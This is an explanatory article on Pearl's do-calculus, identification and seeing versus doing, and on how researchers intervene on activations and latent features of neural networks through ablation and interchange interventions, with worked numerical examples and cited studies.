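# Do-calculus and causal interventions on the latent features of neural networks

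## What are interventions, the do-calculus and latent features?

In causal inference, an intervention changes one part of a system while the other parts go on working as before. The do-calculus, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1995, is a set of three rules for working out the effect of an intervention, often from data collected without intervening. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have borrowed this language. They overwrite some of the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, and describe the resulting change in the output as the effect of an intervention. They often say they have changed a latent feature, which is a quantity they derive from many of those numbers together and take to represent something, such as how favourable a film review is.

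### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that compute each variable from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3, if the grill has a gas supply, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and 0 otherwise. How well the meat cooks, from 0 for raw to 3 for well done, equals the flame if there is meat on the grill, and 0 otherwise. If the grill has a gas supply and meat on it, the knob is at 3 and someone presses the igniter, then the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

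*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives the general form of a causal model. It has background variables, whose values are set outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. Each of its other variables has a function that computes it from its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces the model's causal graph.

The operation do(X = x), or do(x) for short, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. The expression P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model. On the grill, do(flame = 1) might correspond to pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. The meat now comes out rare, because its equation still takes the flame as input. The gas level stays at 3, because its equation does not include the flame. In the graph, the arrows into the flame disappear and the arrow out of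 it remains.

An intervention that fixes a value in this way is a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes a variable's equation without cutting the variable off from its causes. In the encyclopedia's example, researchers pay some parolees a regular sum to find out whether more income reduces reoffending. The payments raise income, but savings, job training and help from relatives still affect it. In neural networks, setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention (Asiaee, 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*), while replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a simpler linear formula is a soft one.

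### Seeing and doing

An observed value carries information about whatever produced it. A value that an experimenter imposes does not, and so the two can support very different predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a worked case. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, without noticing. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. The bananas have no influence on the migraines. Over 1,000 days the expected counts are these:

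| | Days | Days with a banana | Migraines on banana days | Migraines on days without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | 200 | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| Not deficient | 800 | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 170 | 90 |

Someone who only watches Cheryl sees migraines on 170 of 260 banana days (65%) and on 90 of the 740 other days (12%), so bananas seem to cause migraines. Now suppose an experimenter decides each morning whether she eats one. The deficiency no longer affects whether she eats a banana, and she gets a migraine on 26% of days with or without it. In symbols, P(migraine | banana) is 0.65 and P(migraine | do(banana)) is 0.26. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, define an effect as confounded whenever its probability after seeing the cause differs from its probability after setting the cause.

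The gap comes from the weights. Write b for the banana, m for the migraine and k for the state of the deficiency. Both quantities average the migraine rate over deficient and other days:

seeing: P(m | b) = Σₖ P(m | b, k) P(k | b)

doing: P(m | do(b)) = Σₖ P(m | b, k) P(k)

Of the days when Cheryl chose a banana, 69% are deficient days, so the high migraine rate has a weight of 0.69 in the first line. In the second line, its weight is 0.2, the share of deficient days overall. The second line is the adjustment formula. Its right-hand side contains no *do*, so anyone with a record of bananas, migraines and potassium levels can compute it without controlling what Cheryl eats.

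Confounding can also reverse a comparison. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) uses real data on 700 kidney stone patients, in which stone size is a confounder. The observed success rate is 78% for treatment A and 83% for treatment B. After adjustment for stone size, the two rates swap, and A is the better treatment.

Researchers disagree about whether causal questions need their own notation. Pearl has held that purely statistical vocabulary cannot express them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that ordinary probability is enough if the analyst writes one joint model of the observed and altered situations, with the do-operator as a convenient shorthand. The calculations are the same on either view. Both also require the analyst to assume that the deficiency still produces migraines in the same way when someone else controls banana consumption, which the observed data cannot confirm.

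### The three rules of the do-calculus

The adjustment formula works because the potassium record exists and the graph is simple. The do-calculus handles the general case. Its rules use d-separation, a test of whether two sets of variables in the causal graph can carry information about each other once a third set is known. The third set blocks a path between two variables if the path runs through one of its members, as in A → K → B or A ← K → B. A path where two arrows meet head to head, as in A → C ← B, is already blocked and opens only if the third set contains C or something C influences. The third set d-separates the other two if every path between them is blocked.

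In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables. The conditions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models*.

Rule 1, ignoring an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. Once X has its imposed value and W is known, seeing Z adds nothing about Y.

Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation:

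P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z. Setting Z and seeing Z lead to the same prediction about Y, because the only open connection between them runs forward from Z.

Rule 3, ignoring an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph that remains after two deletions: first the arrows into X, then the arrows into those members of Z that do not lead to any member of W. Setting Z makes no difference to Y.

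Cheryl's case shows how a derivation goes. Ordinary probability theory splits the unknown effect into two factors:

P(m | do(b)) = Σₖ P(m | do(b), k) P(k | do(b))

Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(m | b, k). Once the arrows out of the banana are removed, the only path from the banana to the migraine runs back through the deficiency, and conditioning on k blocks it. Rule 3 turns the second factor into P(k), since eating a banana does not alter the deficiency. The result is the adjustment formula. The derivation would also be valid if bananas did cause migraines, and the formula would then give the size of the effect. The derivation does not use Rule 1. That rule would apply if the data also recorded banana peel in the bin, which gives no further information about the migraine once the experimenter has settled whether Cheryl eats the banana.

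The purpose of the calculus is to work out an effect from existing data when an experiment would be impossible, unethical or too expensive. The analyst applies the rules until the expression contains no do. If that succeeds, the effect is identified. Pearl calls an effect identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the data must also agree on the effect. Without the potassium record, the banana effect is not identifiable, because the figures of 65% and 12% fit both Cheryl's actual condition and a model in which bananas bring on migraines directly. Identification also needs positivity, the condition that every value of the cause occurs with non-zero probability in every relevant circumstance. If Cheryl ate a banana on every deficient day, there would be no data on deficient days without one, and the adjustment formula would be missing a value it needs.

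In 2006, Huang and Valtorta, and independently Shpitser and Pearl, proved that the calculus is complete for this purpose. If the graph and the full distribution of the measured variables determine an effect, an analyst can derive its formula using the three rules and ordinary probability. If no such derivation exists, the graph and distribution do not determine the effect, and the analyst needs further assumptions or an experiment.

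In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) confirm the guarantee for the classical problem and for two extensions to experimental data, but show that it fails for arbitrary collections of partial datasets. In their counterexample, a hidden cause influences X and Z, X influences W, and Z influences T. One dataset records X with Z, another X with T, and a third Z with W. Together, these datasets determine the joint distribution of W and T, which none of them records, but the rules cannot derive it. A derivation by the rules produces one formula made of sums, products and quotients, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no such formula is correct for every model with this graph. Solving a system of linear equations does give the distribution.

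### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, now widely known as the ladder of causation. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to the internals of language models. Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a quantity h inside it tends to be high for favourable reviews.

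The first level is association, P(y | h), which describes whether a high h goes with the label "positive". An analyst can measure this by recording h and the label over many reviews. The second level is intervention, P(y | do(h = c)), which is how often the network answers "positive" if someone holds h at the value c, whatever the review. The third level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case that has already happened. For example, if the network labelled a particular review negative with h low, would it have labelled the same review positive had h been high? To compute a counterfactual from a model, one first uses the observations to update the background variables, then replaces the equation for h, and then recalculates the output.

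Even a perfect experiment may not settle a counterfactual question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a hypothetical example in which 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6% of people not exposed, and there is no confounding. Ted was exposed and has lung cancer, and the question is whether he would have stayed healthy without the exposure. If asbestos never prevents cancer, then 6 of every 11 exposed people with cancer would have developed it anyway, so the probability that Ted would have stayed healthy is 5/11, or about 45%. But the same percentages also fit a population in which, for every 100 people exposed, asbestos causes all 11 cases and prevents 6 others. In that population, Ted would certainly have stayed healthy. The experiment therefore shows only that the probability is between 45% and 100%.

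### Activations, the residual stream and latent features

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer computes a vector of numbers from the input x, each later layer computes another vector from the previous one, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers computed between the input and the output are called activations. Layer l computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), starting from a⁽⁰⁾ = x. This is already a structural causal model, with the input as its background variable and one equation per layer. Asiaee adds that the network has no randomness of its own, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation.

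Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of activations for each token from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made influential the view of this vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block works on one token at a time. Each adds its output to the stream, as the update equations in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) show:

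x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The bare x in the first line and the bare x_mid in the second are the skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block unchanged. In the causal graph, a skip connection is an arrow that bypasses the block, so when a researcher overwrites one block's output, everything that earlier blocks added to the stream can still reach later layers. Overwriting the whole vector at one token closes that route for that token, but later attention blocks can still bring in information about the sentence from other tokens.

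A latent feature is a quantity that researchers compute from an activation vector. The simplest kind is a direction, given by a vector w of length 1. Its value for an activation vector h is the dot product w·h. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 4), the value is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Several directions together span a subspace, which can represent a feature that needs more than one number. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace, so further evidence is needed to tell whether a given one means anything.

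Sparse autoencoders supply many candidate directions. Researchers use them partly because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained on the activations of the network being studied. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the two sets of weights it learns: an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation of h from z. Training rewards a close reconstruction with most entries of z at zero. Each entry is a unit with its own direction in the decoder, so h becomes roughly a sum of a few directions. For GPT-2, a small early language model, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses autoencoders with about 32,000 units for a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so the directions cannot all be linearly independent. Joshi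 and colleagues point out that good reconstruction does not single out one set of directions as the right one.

If the value of some direction predicts very well whether the network will call a review positive, that is evidence from the lowest level of the ladder. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare such evidence to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. The wording of the review may raise the direction's value and produce the label by separate routes, just as the potassium deficiency caused both the banana eating and the migraines. Researchers overwrite the direction's value during a run to break its link to the wording.

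The flame on the grill was a variable with its own equation, but a latent feature is a summary of activations, and different activations can have the same summary. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both give the direction above a value of 5. Setting the feature to 5 does not specify which vector to use. The network may process the two differently, and one of them may be a state that it never reaches on ordinary inputs. So when does overwriting a latent feature show what that feature causes?

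## What is left for the do-calculus to do when every equation of the network is known?

The do-calculus is for analysts who have a causal graph and a record of past observations but cannot experiment. A researcher with a trained network has every equation and can experiment at will. Running the network is enough to find the effect of overwriting a raw activation, so the calculus adds little. It becomes useful when the variables are groups or summaries of activations.

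### Running the network instead of deriving the effect

Asiaee writes a small network with two hidden layers as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are vectors of activations, and Y is the output. To overwrite H₁ with a vector c, a researcher pauses the run after the first layer, puts c in place of f₁(X), and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The equations are now H₁ = c, H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). One equation has become a constant and the others are unchanged, which is exactly the definition of do(H₁ = c).

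In 2019, Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated a network as a structural causal model to measure how strongly each input feature affects the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues did the same inside a 7-billion-parameter language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured the change in the score of the token that had been most likely before the replacement.

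McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers studying a neural network are in almost the opposite position from the usual one in causal inference. An epidemiologist knows what smoking and cancer are, but does not know the equations that connect them and cannot assign people to smoke. A researcher studying a network knows the whole causal model, including every parameter, can read every variable at once, and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly. But the network has an enormous number of variables, and most have no obvious meaning.

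For one input, one run of the altered network gives the effect. For a population of inputs, P(y | do(H₁ = c)) is the share of inputs on which the altered network outputs y. Identification is trivial, but a researcher who cannot run every input still has the statistical problem of estimating that share from a sample. By a standard bound that Asiaee applies to such experiments, 738 randomly drawn runs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, if the researcher fixes the number in advance.

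Counterfactuals about raw activations also become easy. The asbestos data could not settle Ted's case because they did not include what was particular to Ted. In a network, the researcher knows the input and every equation, so nothing is hidden, and rerunning the same prompt with a different activation gives the answer. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is too pessimistic for claims about a fully specified activation vector, but the difficulty is real for claims about a concept when nobody has specified which vector would change it.

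### When seeing and doing agree, and when they do not

In the network above, every route from the input to the output passes through H₁. Suppose some inputs naturally produce the value c. On those inputs the output is f₃(f₂(c)), and if a researcher imposes c on any other input, the output is again f₃(f₂(c)). Seeing and doing therefore agree:

P(y | do(H₁ = c)) = P(y | H₁ = c)

Rule 2 of the do-calculus gives the same result from the graph alone. After deleting the arrows out of H₁, no path connects it to Y, so setting H₁ to a value gives the same distribution over Y as observing that value. Rules 1 and 3 show that once H₁ is set, neither observing the input nor setting it makes any difference to the output. If no input produces c, the altered run still has an output, but there are no natural runs to compare it with. In a transformer, cutting every route from input to output means overwriting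 the whole residual stream at every token.

Most replacements are narrower and leave a path around the overwritten part. In the smallest example, X is a fair coin flip, either 0 or 1. A hidden activation is h = X, and the output is y = X, which reaches y through a skip connection that does not use h.

On natural runs h and y are always equal, so P(y = 1 | h = 1) = 1. If a researcher holds h at 1 on every run, the output still equals the coin, so P(y = 1 | do(h = 1)) = 1/2. Rule 2 does not apply, because the path h ← X → y stays open, but Rule 3 does, because no arrow leaves h. Rule 3 reduces P(y = 1 | do(h = 1)) to P(y = 1), which is 1/2.

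This is why a successful probe does not show that a network uses a feature. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations, without altering the run. In the coin network, a probe on h would predict both the coin and the output perfectly, yet h has no effect on the output.

Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model refusing a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. They report that in practice, a probe can be highly accurate even when pushing activations along its direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

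### Why recording the input does not help

In the migraine example, a record of potassium levels was enough to remove the confounding. The common cause in the coin network is the input, which every researcher has on file. So one might hope to find the effect of h from natural runs by adjusting for X. An analyst who does not yet know whether the output uses h would write

P(y | do(h)) = Σₓ P(y | h, x) P(x)

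For h = 1 this formula needs the output on runs with h = 1 and x = 0. There are no such runs, because h always equals x. The natural data leave two cases open, namely h = 1 with x = 0, and h = 0 with x = 1. Four different circuits fit the data perfectly:

| How the network computes y | P(y = 1 \| do(h = 1)) | P(y = 1 \| do(h = 0)) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copies h | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if x and h are both 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
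| 1 if x or h is 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

More natural runs would not narrow the list, but two replacements would. Setting h to 1 on a run with x = 0 fills one gap, and setting h to 0 on a run with x = 1 fills the other. Replacement is powerful because it produces combinations of x and h that ordinary inputs never produce. For the same reason, it can put a network into states that its training never prepared it for.

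*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for binary variables without noise. If m combinations of inputs to the equations never occur in the data, 2ᵐ models fit the data equally well. The coin network has m = 2, so four circuits fit. For any method that learns from observation alone, the worst-case error in predicting interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two of those models. More data do not lower this minimum if ordinary inputs can never produce the missing combinations.

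They also demonstrate the problem on images of three coloured digits in which ink colour tracks digit size. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which colour-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues chose edits on which the surviving explanations disagreed, and needed an average of 13.6 per image to determine how a network would respond to every permitted edit. The answers are guaranteed to be correct only if the true explanation is among the candidates. If a network bypasses a unit on which every candidate relies, as the skip connection bypasses h, a certificate that covers interventions on that unit can be wrong without warning. Twenty additional random interventions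 refuted 69% of such certificates.

The missing runs violate positivity. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, call a variable functional if its direct causes determine its value, so that each possible value has probability 0 or 1 given those causes. If h is functional and the record contains all of its direct causes, positivity can hold only if h never varies. Chen and Darwiche prove that most causal effects are not identifiable without some form of positivity.

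Cheryl's data escaped the problem because her choices had causes that nobody recorded. On both kinds of day she sometimes ate a banana and sometimes did not. In a network, leaving part of the input out of the record has a similar effect. Suppose the input has two independent parts: the fair coin A, and a second part B that is 1 on a quarter of inputs. The activation h copies A, except that it takes the opposite value when B is 1. The output copies A and ignores h. An analyst who records A, h and y, but not B, sees all four combinations of A and h. Among runs with h = 1, the output is 1 on 3/4 of them. Adjusting for A gives

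P(y = 1 | do(h = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

which is correct, and the analyst found it without overwriting anything. The unrecorded B did the work of an experimenter who sometimes flips h at random.

Adjusting for A works only if B has no path to the output except through h. Suppose the skip connection also carries B, so that y always equals h even though the network still does not use h to compute y. Adjusting for A now gives P(y = 1 | do(h = 1)) = 1, while the true value remains 1/2. Recording the full input does not(fix) this, because adjustment would then require seeing the same input with different values of h, and the input determines h. If the analyst records only part of the input, an unrecorded part may confound the result. Such confounding is hard to rule out in a transformer, because skip connections carry a great deal of information past any single component.

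Determinism can also help with identification. A hidden variable that influences both the cause and the outcome can prevent identification, but Chen and Darwiche show that some effects become identifiable once the analyst knows that certain variables are functional, even without knowing the functions. For example, if the hidden variable is a fixed function of variables in the record, the analyst can adjust for those instead. The cause must still vary while those variables stay fixed, which an activation cannot do when the record holds the whole input.

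Another way to avoid overwriting is to change the input until the activation takes the desired value, so that the network never enters an artificial state. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, does this in small networks, changing the input step by step to lower the activity of a group of neurons and then testing which other neurons change. But in the coin network, the only way to bring h from 1 to 0 is to change the coin, which also changes the output, even though the output does not depend on h. The same problem appears in Bleher's hand-built network that sorts points into the four quadrants of a plane, where the method found links in both directions between first-layer neurons and a later neuron that marks the quadrant. Overwriting the later neuron could not affect the first layer, so the backward links must come from the shared input. The links show which neurons vary together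 when the input changes, not what each neuron causes.

### What determinism does to d-separation

The conditions of the three rules are statements about d-separation. In a deterministic network, analysts can still infer that two variables are independent in the data if the graph separates them, but they can't infer dependence from a lack of separation. A rule therefore still holds whenever its condition is met and the probabilities in it are defined.

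The other half is faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent in the data only if the graph separates them. Analysts rely on it to infer that an arrow is missing. In the coin network, h and y are constants once X is known, and a constant is independent of everything, so h and y are independent given X in all four circuits of the table. An analyst who concluded from this that no arrow runs from h to y would be wrong about three of the circuits.

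*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of numbers, their mean, and a third variable that equals the mean plus some noise. Once the mean is known, the individual numbers give no further information about the third variable, and neither does the mean once the numbers are known. In any causal graph, d-separations matching these two independences would together imply that the third variable is unrelated to both the numbers and the mean, which is false. So no causal graph of these variables has d-separations that match the independences exactly. A latent feature is a function of its activations, as the mean is of the numbers, so a graph that includes both the feature and its activations has the same problem.

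A stronger test, D-separation with a capital D, accounts for determinism by also counting a path as blocked if the known variables fix the value of a variable on it. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) traces the test to work by Geiger and colleagues in 1990. The test removes the mismatch in the coin network, but it does not help find the circuit. Knowing the whole input fixes every activation, so the test separates every pair of activations, whether or not one affects the other.

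Garrabrant and colleagues propose replacing the graph with a set of independent background factors and tracking which factors each variable depends on. Their test of independence also covers means, sums and other functions of variables. It would not distinguish the four circuits in the coin example either, because h and y depend only on the coin in each circuit. Distinguishing them requires overwriting h.

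### Groups of activations

Few researchers want to know the effect of a single neuron. Bleher notes that in a fully connected network, intervening on individual neurons reveals a link to every neuron downstream, which just reproduces the architecture. Claims about networks usually concern groups, such as an attention layer or all the activations at one token. Researchers can apply the do-calculus to such groups without describing the connections inside them.

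In *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs*, Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues show how to draw a causal graph over groups of variables. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows with no cycles. To build a cluster DAG, an analyst divides the variables into groups and draws an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first directly causes any member of the second. A two-headed arrow connects two groups if a member of one shares a hidden cause with a member of the other. The grouping is admissible if the resulting graph has no cycles.

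Pearl's three rules hold for a cluster DAG, with groups of variables in place of single variables. If the rules identify an effect, the resulting formula is correct for every detailed graph that fits the grouping. If a rule does not apply, it fails in at least one of those detailed graphs.

Tokens in a language model are a convenient example. In the models that McGrath and colleagues describe, activations at a later token never influence those at an earlier one. Put all the activations at each token into one group, and every arrow between groups points forward in the text. Rule 3 then gives

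P(output at token 2 | do(activations at token 5)) = P(output at token 2)

This holds for any weights and any values a researcher might write into token 5. Grouping by layer is admissible for the same reason. A group with neurons from layers 1 and 3 is usually not admissible, because arrows run from it to layer 2 and back. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) extends the calculus to groupings of this kind.

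Grouping variables can also make an identifiable effect unidentifiable. Anand and colleagues use a medical graph in which the blood-pressure drug lisinopril affects strokes through sleep quality. If the analyst groups age, blood pressure, other illnesses and medication history together and leaves sleep quality separate, the effect can be identified by combining the drug's effect on sleep quality with the effect of sleep quality on strokes. If sleep quality and blood pressure are in the same group, the effect is no longer identifiable.

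An effect that is identifiable in the grouped graph is also identifiable in the original, as long as the grouping creates no cycles. The reverse requires further conditions, and *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad class of groupings that meet them, for effects between variables outside the group. One of these conditions is that every direct cause of the group can reach every direct effect of the group by a path through it. A fully connected layer has this property, but a handful of neurons picked from several layers may not. If an effect in a network is not identifiable in the grouped graph, the researcher therefore has reason to check the detailed graph, which is available.

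Nykänen and colleagues assume that every combination of values of the recorded variables has positive probability. Grouping activations does not make this true, because even a vector h of a thousand activations is still a function of the input, and the adjustment formula still requires pairs of values that never occur. Cluster DAGs show which effects must be zero and which variables an analyst would have to adjust for. The sizes of the effects still have to be estimated by replacing activations, or from natural variation in parts of the input that do not confound the effect.

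### Summaries that lose information

Unlike a cluster, which keeps every activation inside it, a latent feature keeps only a summary. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, study when an intervention on such a summary is still meaningful. Earlier theories required a condition that Xia and Bareinboim call abstract invariance: two detailed states may share a summary value only if they have the same consequences at the level of the summaries. Total cholesterol violates this condition because it is the sum of one kind that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it.

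The worked example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 get 90% of claims approved, and plan 2 gets 10% approved. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. An analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" cannot predict the approval rate if someone sets the plan to "cheap", because it would be 90% under plan 1 and 10% under plan 2.

Xia and Bareinboim resolve this by treating the intervention as a random draw. Setting the plan to "cheap" means choosing among the cheap plans in the proportions in which they naturally occur, given the direct causes of the plan. Here the direct cause is the company:

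| | Plan 1, share of cheap plans | Plan 2, share of cheap plans | Approval after setting "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Company 2 | 20% | 80% | 26% |

The company affects approval only through the plan, so in the original graph it makes no difference once someone has set the plan. After the summary it does make a difference, because it carries information about which cheap plan a customer gets. An analyst who kept the original arrows would apply the rules of the do-calculus to the wrong graph. Xia and Bareinboim correct the graph by adding an arrow from the company to approval, and they make similar additions where there are hidden causes. They prove that the standard identification methods are then valid for the summaries.

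In the example, the analyst can adjust for the company. If both companies are equally common, as the set-up states, the average effect of setting "cheap" is 50% approval. (The paper's calculation uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and gives 59.6%.) The method identifies only this average, not the effect of either cheap plan, and the average would change if the companies began to offer the plans in different proportions.

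Xia and Bareinboim also tested the correction on coloured images of handwritten digits, summarising each image as light or dark. They trained models to estimate how the shade affects a label for the image's colour, given the digit. The model with the uncorrected graph could not learn the right answer. The error of the model with the added arrow fell as the sample grew, and was lower than that of a model that used the full images.

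The same construction could in principle define what it means to set a latent feature. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 2.5), which both give the example direction a value of 5, correspond to two cheap plans. Setting the feature to 5 would mean drawing an activation vector from those that naturally have this value, given their causes. But in a network, the causes include the input, and each input produces exactly one vector. If the feature has the value 2 on some review, that review has no natural vector with the value 5 to draw.

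The researcher therefore has to condition on less than the full input. One could draw from all reviews on which the feature is 5, or only from those of the same length or about the same film. Each choice defines a different intervention, and the measured effects can differ as much as those of the two insurance companies.

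## How are latent features replaced, and what does each replacement measure?

Researchers usually use one of a few standard formulas to compute the vector h′ that replaces an activation vector h. They rarely draw h′ from the natural activations that share a chosen feature value. The formulas differ in where the new feature value comes from and how much of the original vector they keep, and both affect what the experiment measures.

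### Ablation

To ablate a component is to replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Researchers do this to find out how much the output depends on the component. Three choices are common:

zero ablation: h′ = 0

mean ablation: h′ = E[h], the average over a set of reference inputs

resampling ablation: h′ = h(x̃), the activation on a randomly drawn input x̃

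Suppose a single activation h is 1 or 3 with equal chance, and the output is y = max(0, h − 1.5). On an input with h = 3, the output is 1.5. The effect of removing h is the drop from that value:

| Replacement | New h | New output | Effect when h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Resampling | 1 or 3 | 0 or 1.5 | 0.75 on average |

The three methods have different estimands, so more data would not bring their results closer together. If f is the function from h to y, zero ablation measures f(3) − f(0), mean ablation measures f(3) − f(2), and resampling measures f(3) minus the average of f(1) and f(3). If f were a straight line, mean ablation and resampling would agree, because the output at the average h would equal the average output, but zero ablation would still differ from both.

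Averaging over inputs changes the numbers again. When h is 1, the output is 0, and mean ablation and resampling raise it. Over both kinds of input, the output drops by an average of 0.75 under zero ablation, 0.25 under mean ablation and 0 under resampling. Resampling has no average effect here because it only shuffles the values of h among the inputs. Researchers therefore often average the squared change or another measure of loss instead.

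*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. In the example, the activation of 3 splits into an average of 2 and a deviation of 1. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zero ablation is therefore suited to measuring the effect of deleting the component, and mean ablation to measuring what depends on its variation between inputs.

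Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. In the example, writing h = 1 into a run with h = 3 makes the later computation proceed as if the input were a different one. To reduce spoofing, they replace h with the constant a* that keeps the outputs closest to the original ones on average:

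a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f(a), f(h))]

With squared error as the loss L, a* is 2.25 in the example, and the output is always 0.75. The average squared change is then about 0.56, compared with 0.63 for mean ablation and 1.13 for both zero ablation and resampling. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input gives a lower loss.

Li and Janson also compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, so the next word should be "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the loss measured by the older methods. This conclusion follows if a component's importance is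 defined by the best performance the network could reach without information from it. Zero ablation can still be the right measurement for someone who plans to delete the component.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention takes the replacement from one particular input. The researcher runs the network on the source input and saves the activation, then runs it on the base input, overwrites the activation with the saved one and lets the later layers finish:

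h′ = h(x_source)

In the example, if the base has h = 3, a source with h = 1 lowers the output by 1.5 and a source with h = 3 leaves it unchanged. The resampling effect of 0.75 is the average of 1.5 and 0. An interchange intervention measures whether the output depends on the information the component carries about how two inputs differ. It has no effect if the component's activation is the same on both inputs, even if the output depends heavily on that activation.

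In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) applied both zero ablation and swaps to the same components of GPT-2 small, on prompts that ask for a fact. For a prompt asking who owns Yahoo! Tech, they replaced the first feed-forward block's output at the answer position with its output on a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival. "Yahoo" fell from first place among the predicted tokens to 95th. Over 500 pairs of prompts, zero ablation ranked this block ninth among the network's 24 attention and feed-forward blocks, while the swap-based method ranked it first. Swapping in the wrong content disrupted the output more than removing the content did, with an average squared change 2.3 times as large.

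The choice of source also helps show what information a component carries. Guo, Du and Chen used sources that shared either the subject or the type of fact with the base prompt, and scaled the squared change in the output by the output's variance. For the first feed-forward block, the score was 0.214 when the source shared neither, 0.172 when it shared the subject and 0.081 when it shared the type of fact. For a later attention block, sharing the subject reduced the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing the type of fact had little effect. The feed-forward block's contribution therefore depends mainly on the type of fact, and the attention block's mainly on the subject.

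### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Many interchange experiments use a clean input, on which the network shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted version, on which it does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes three runs, one on the clean input, one on the corrupted input and one with the replacement. Noising inserts an activation from the corrupted run into a run on the clean input, and denoising does the reverse.

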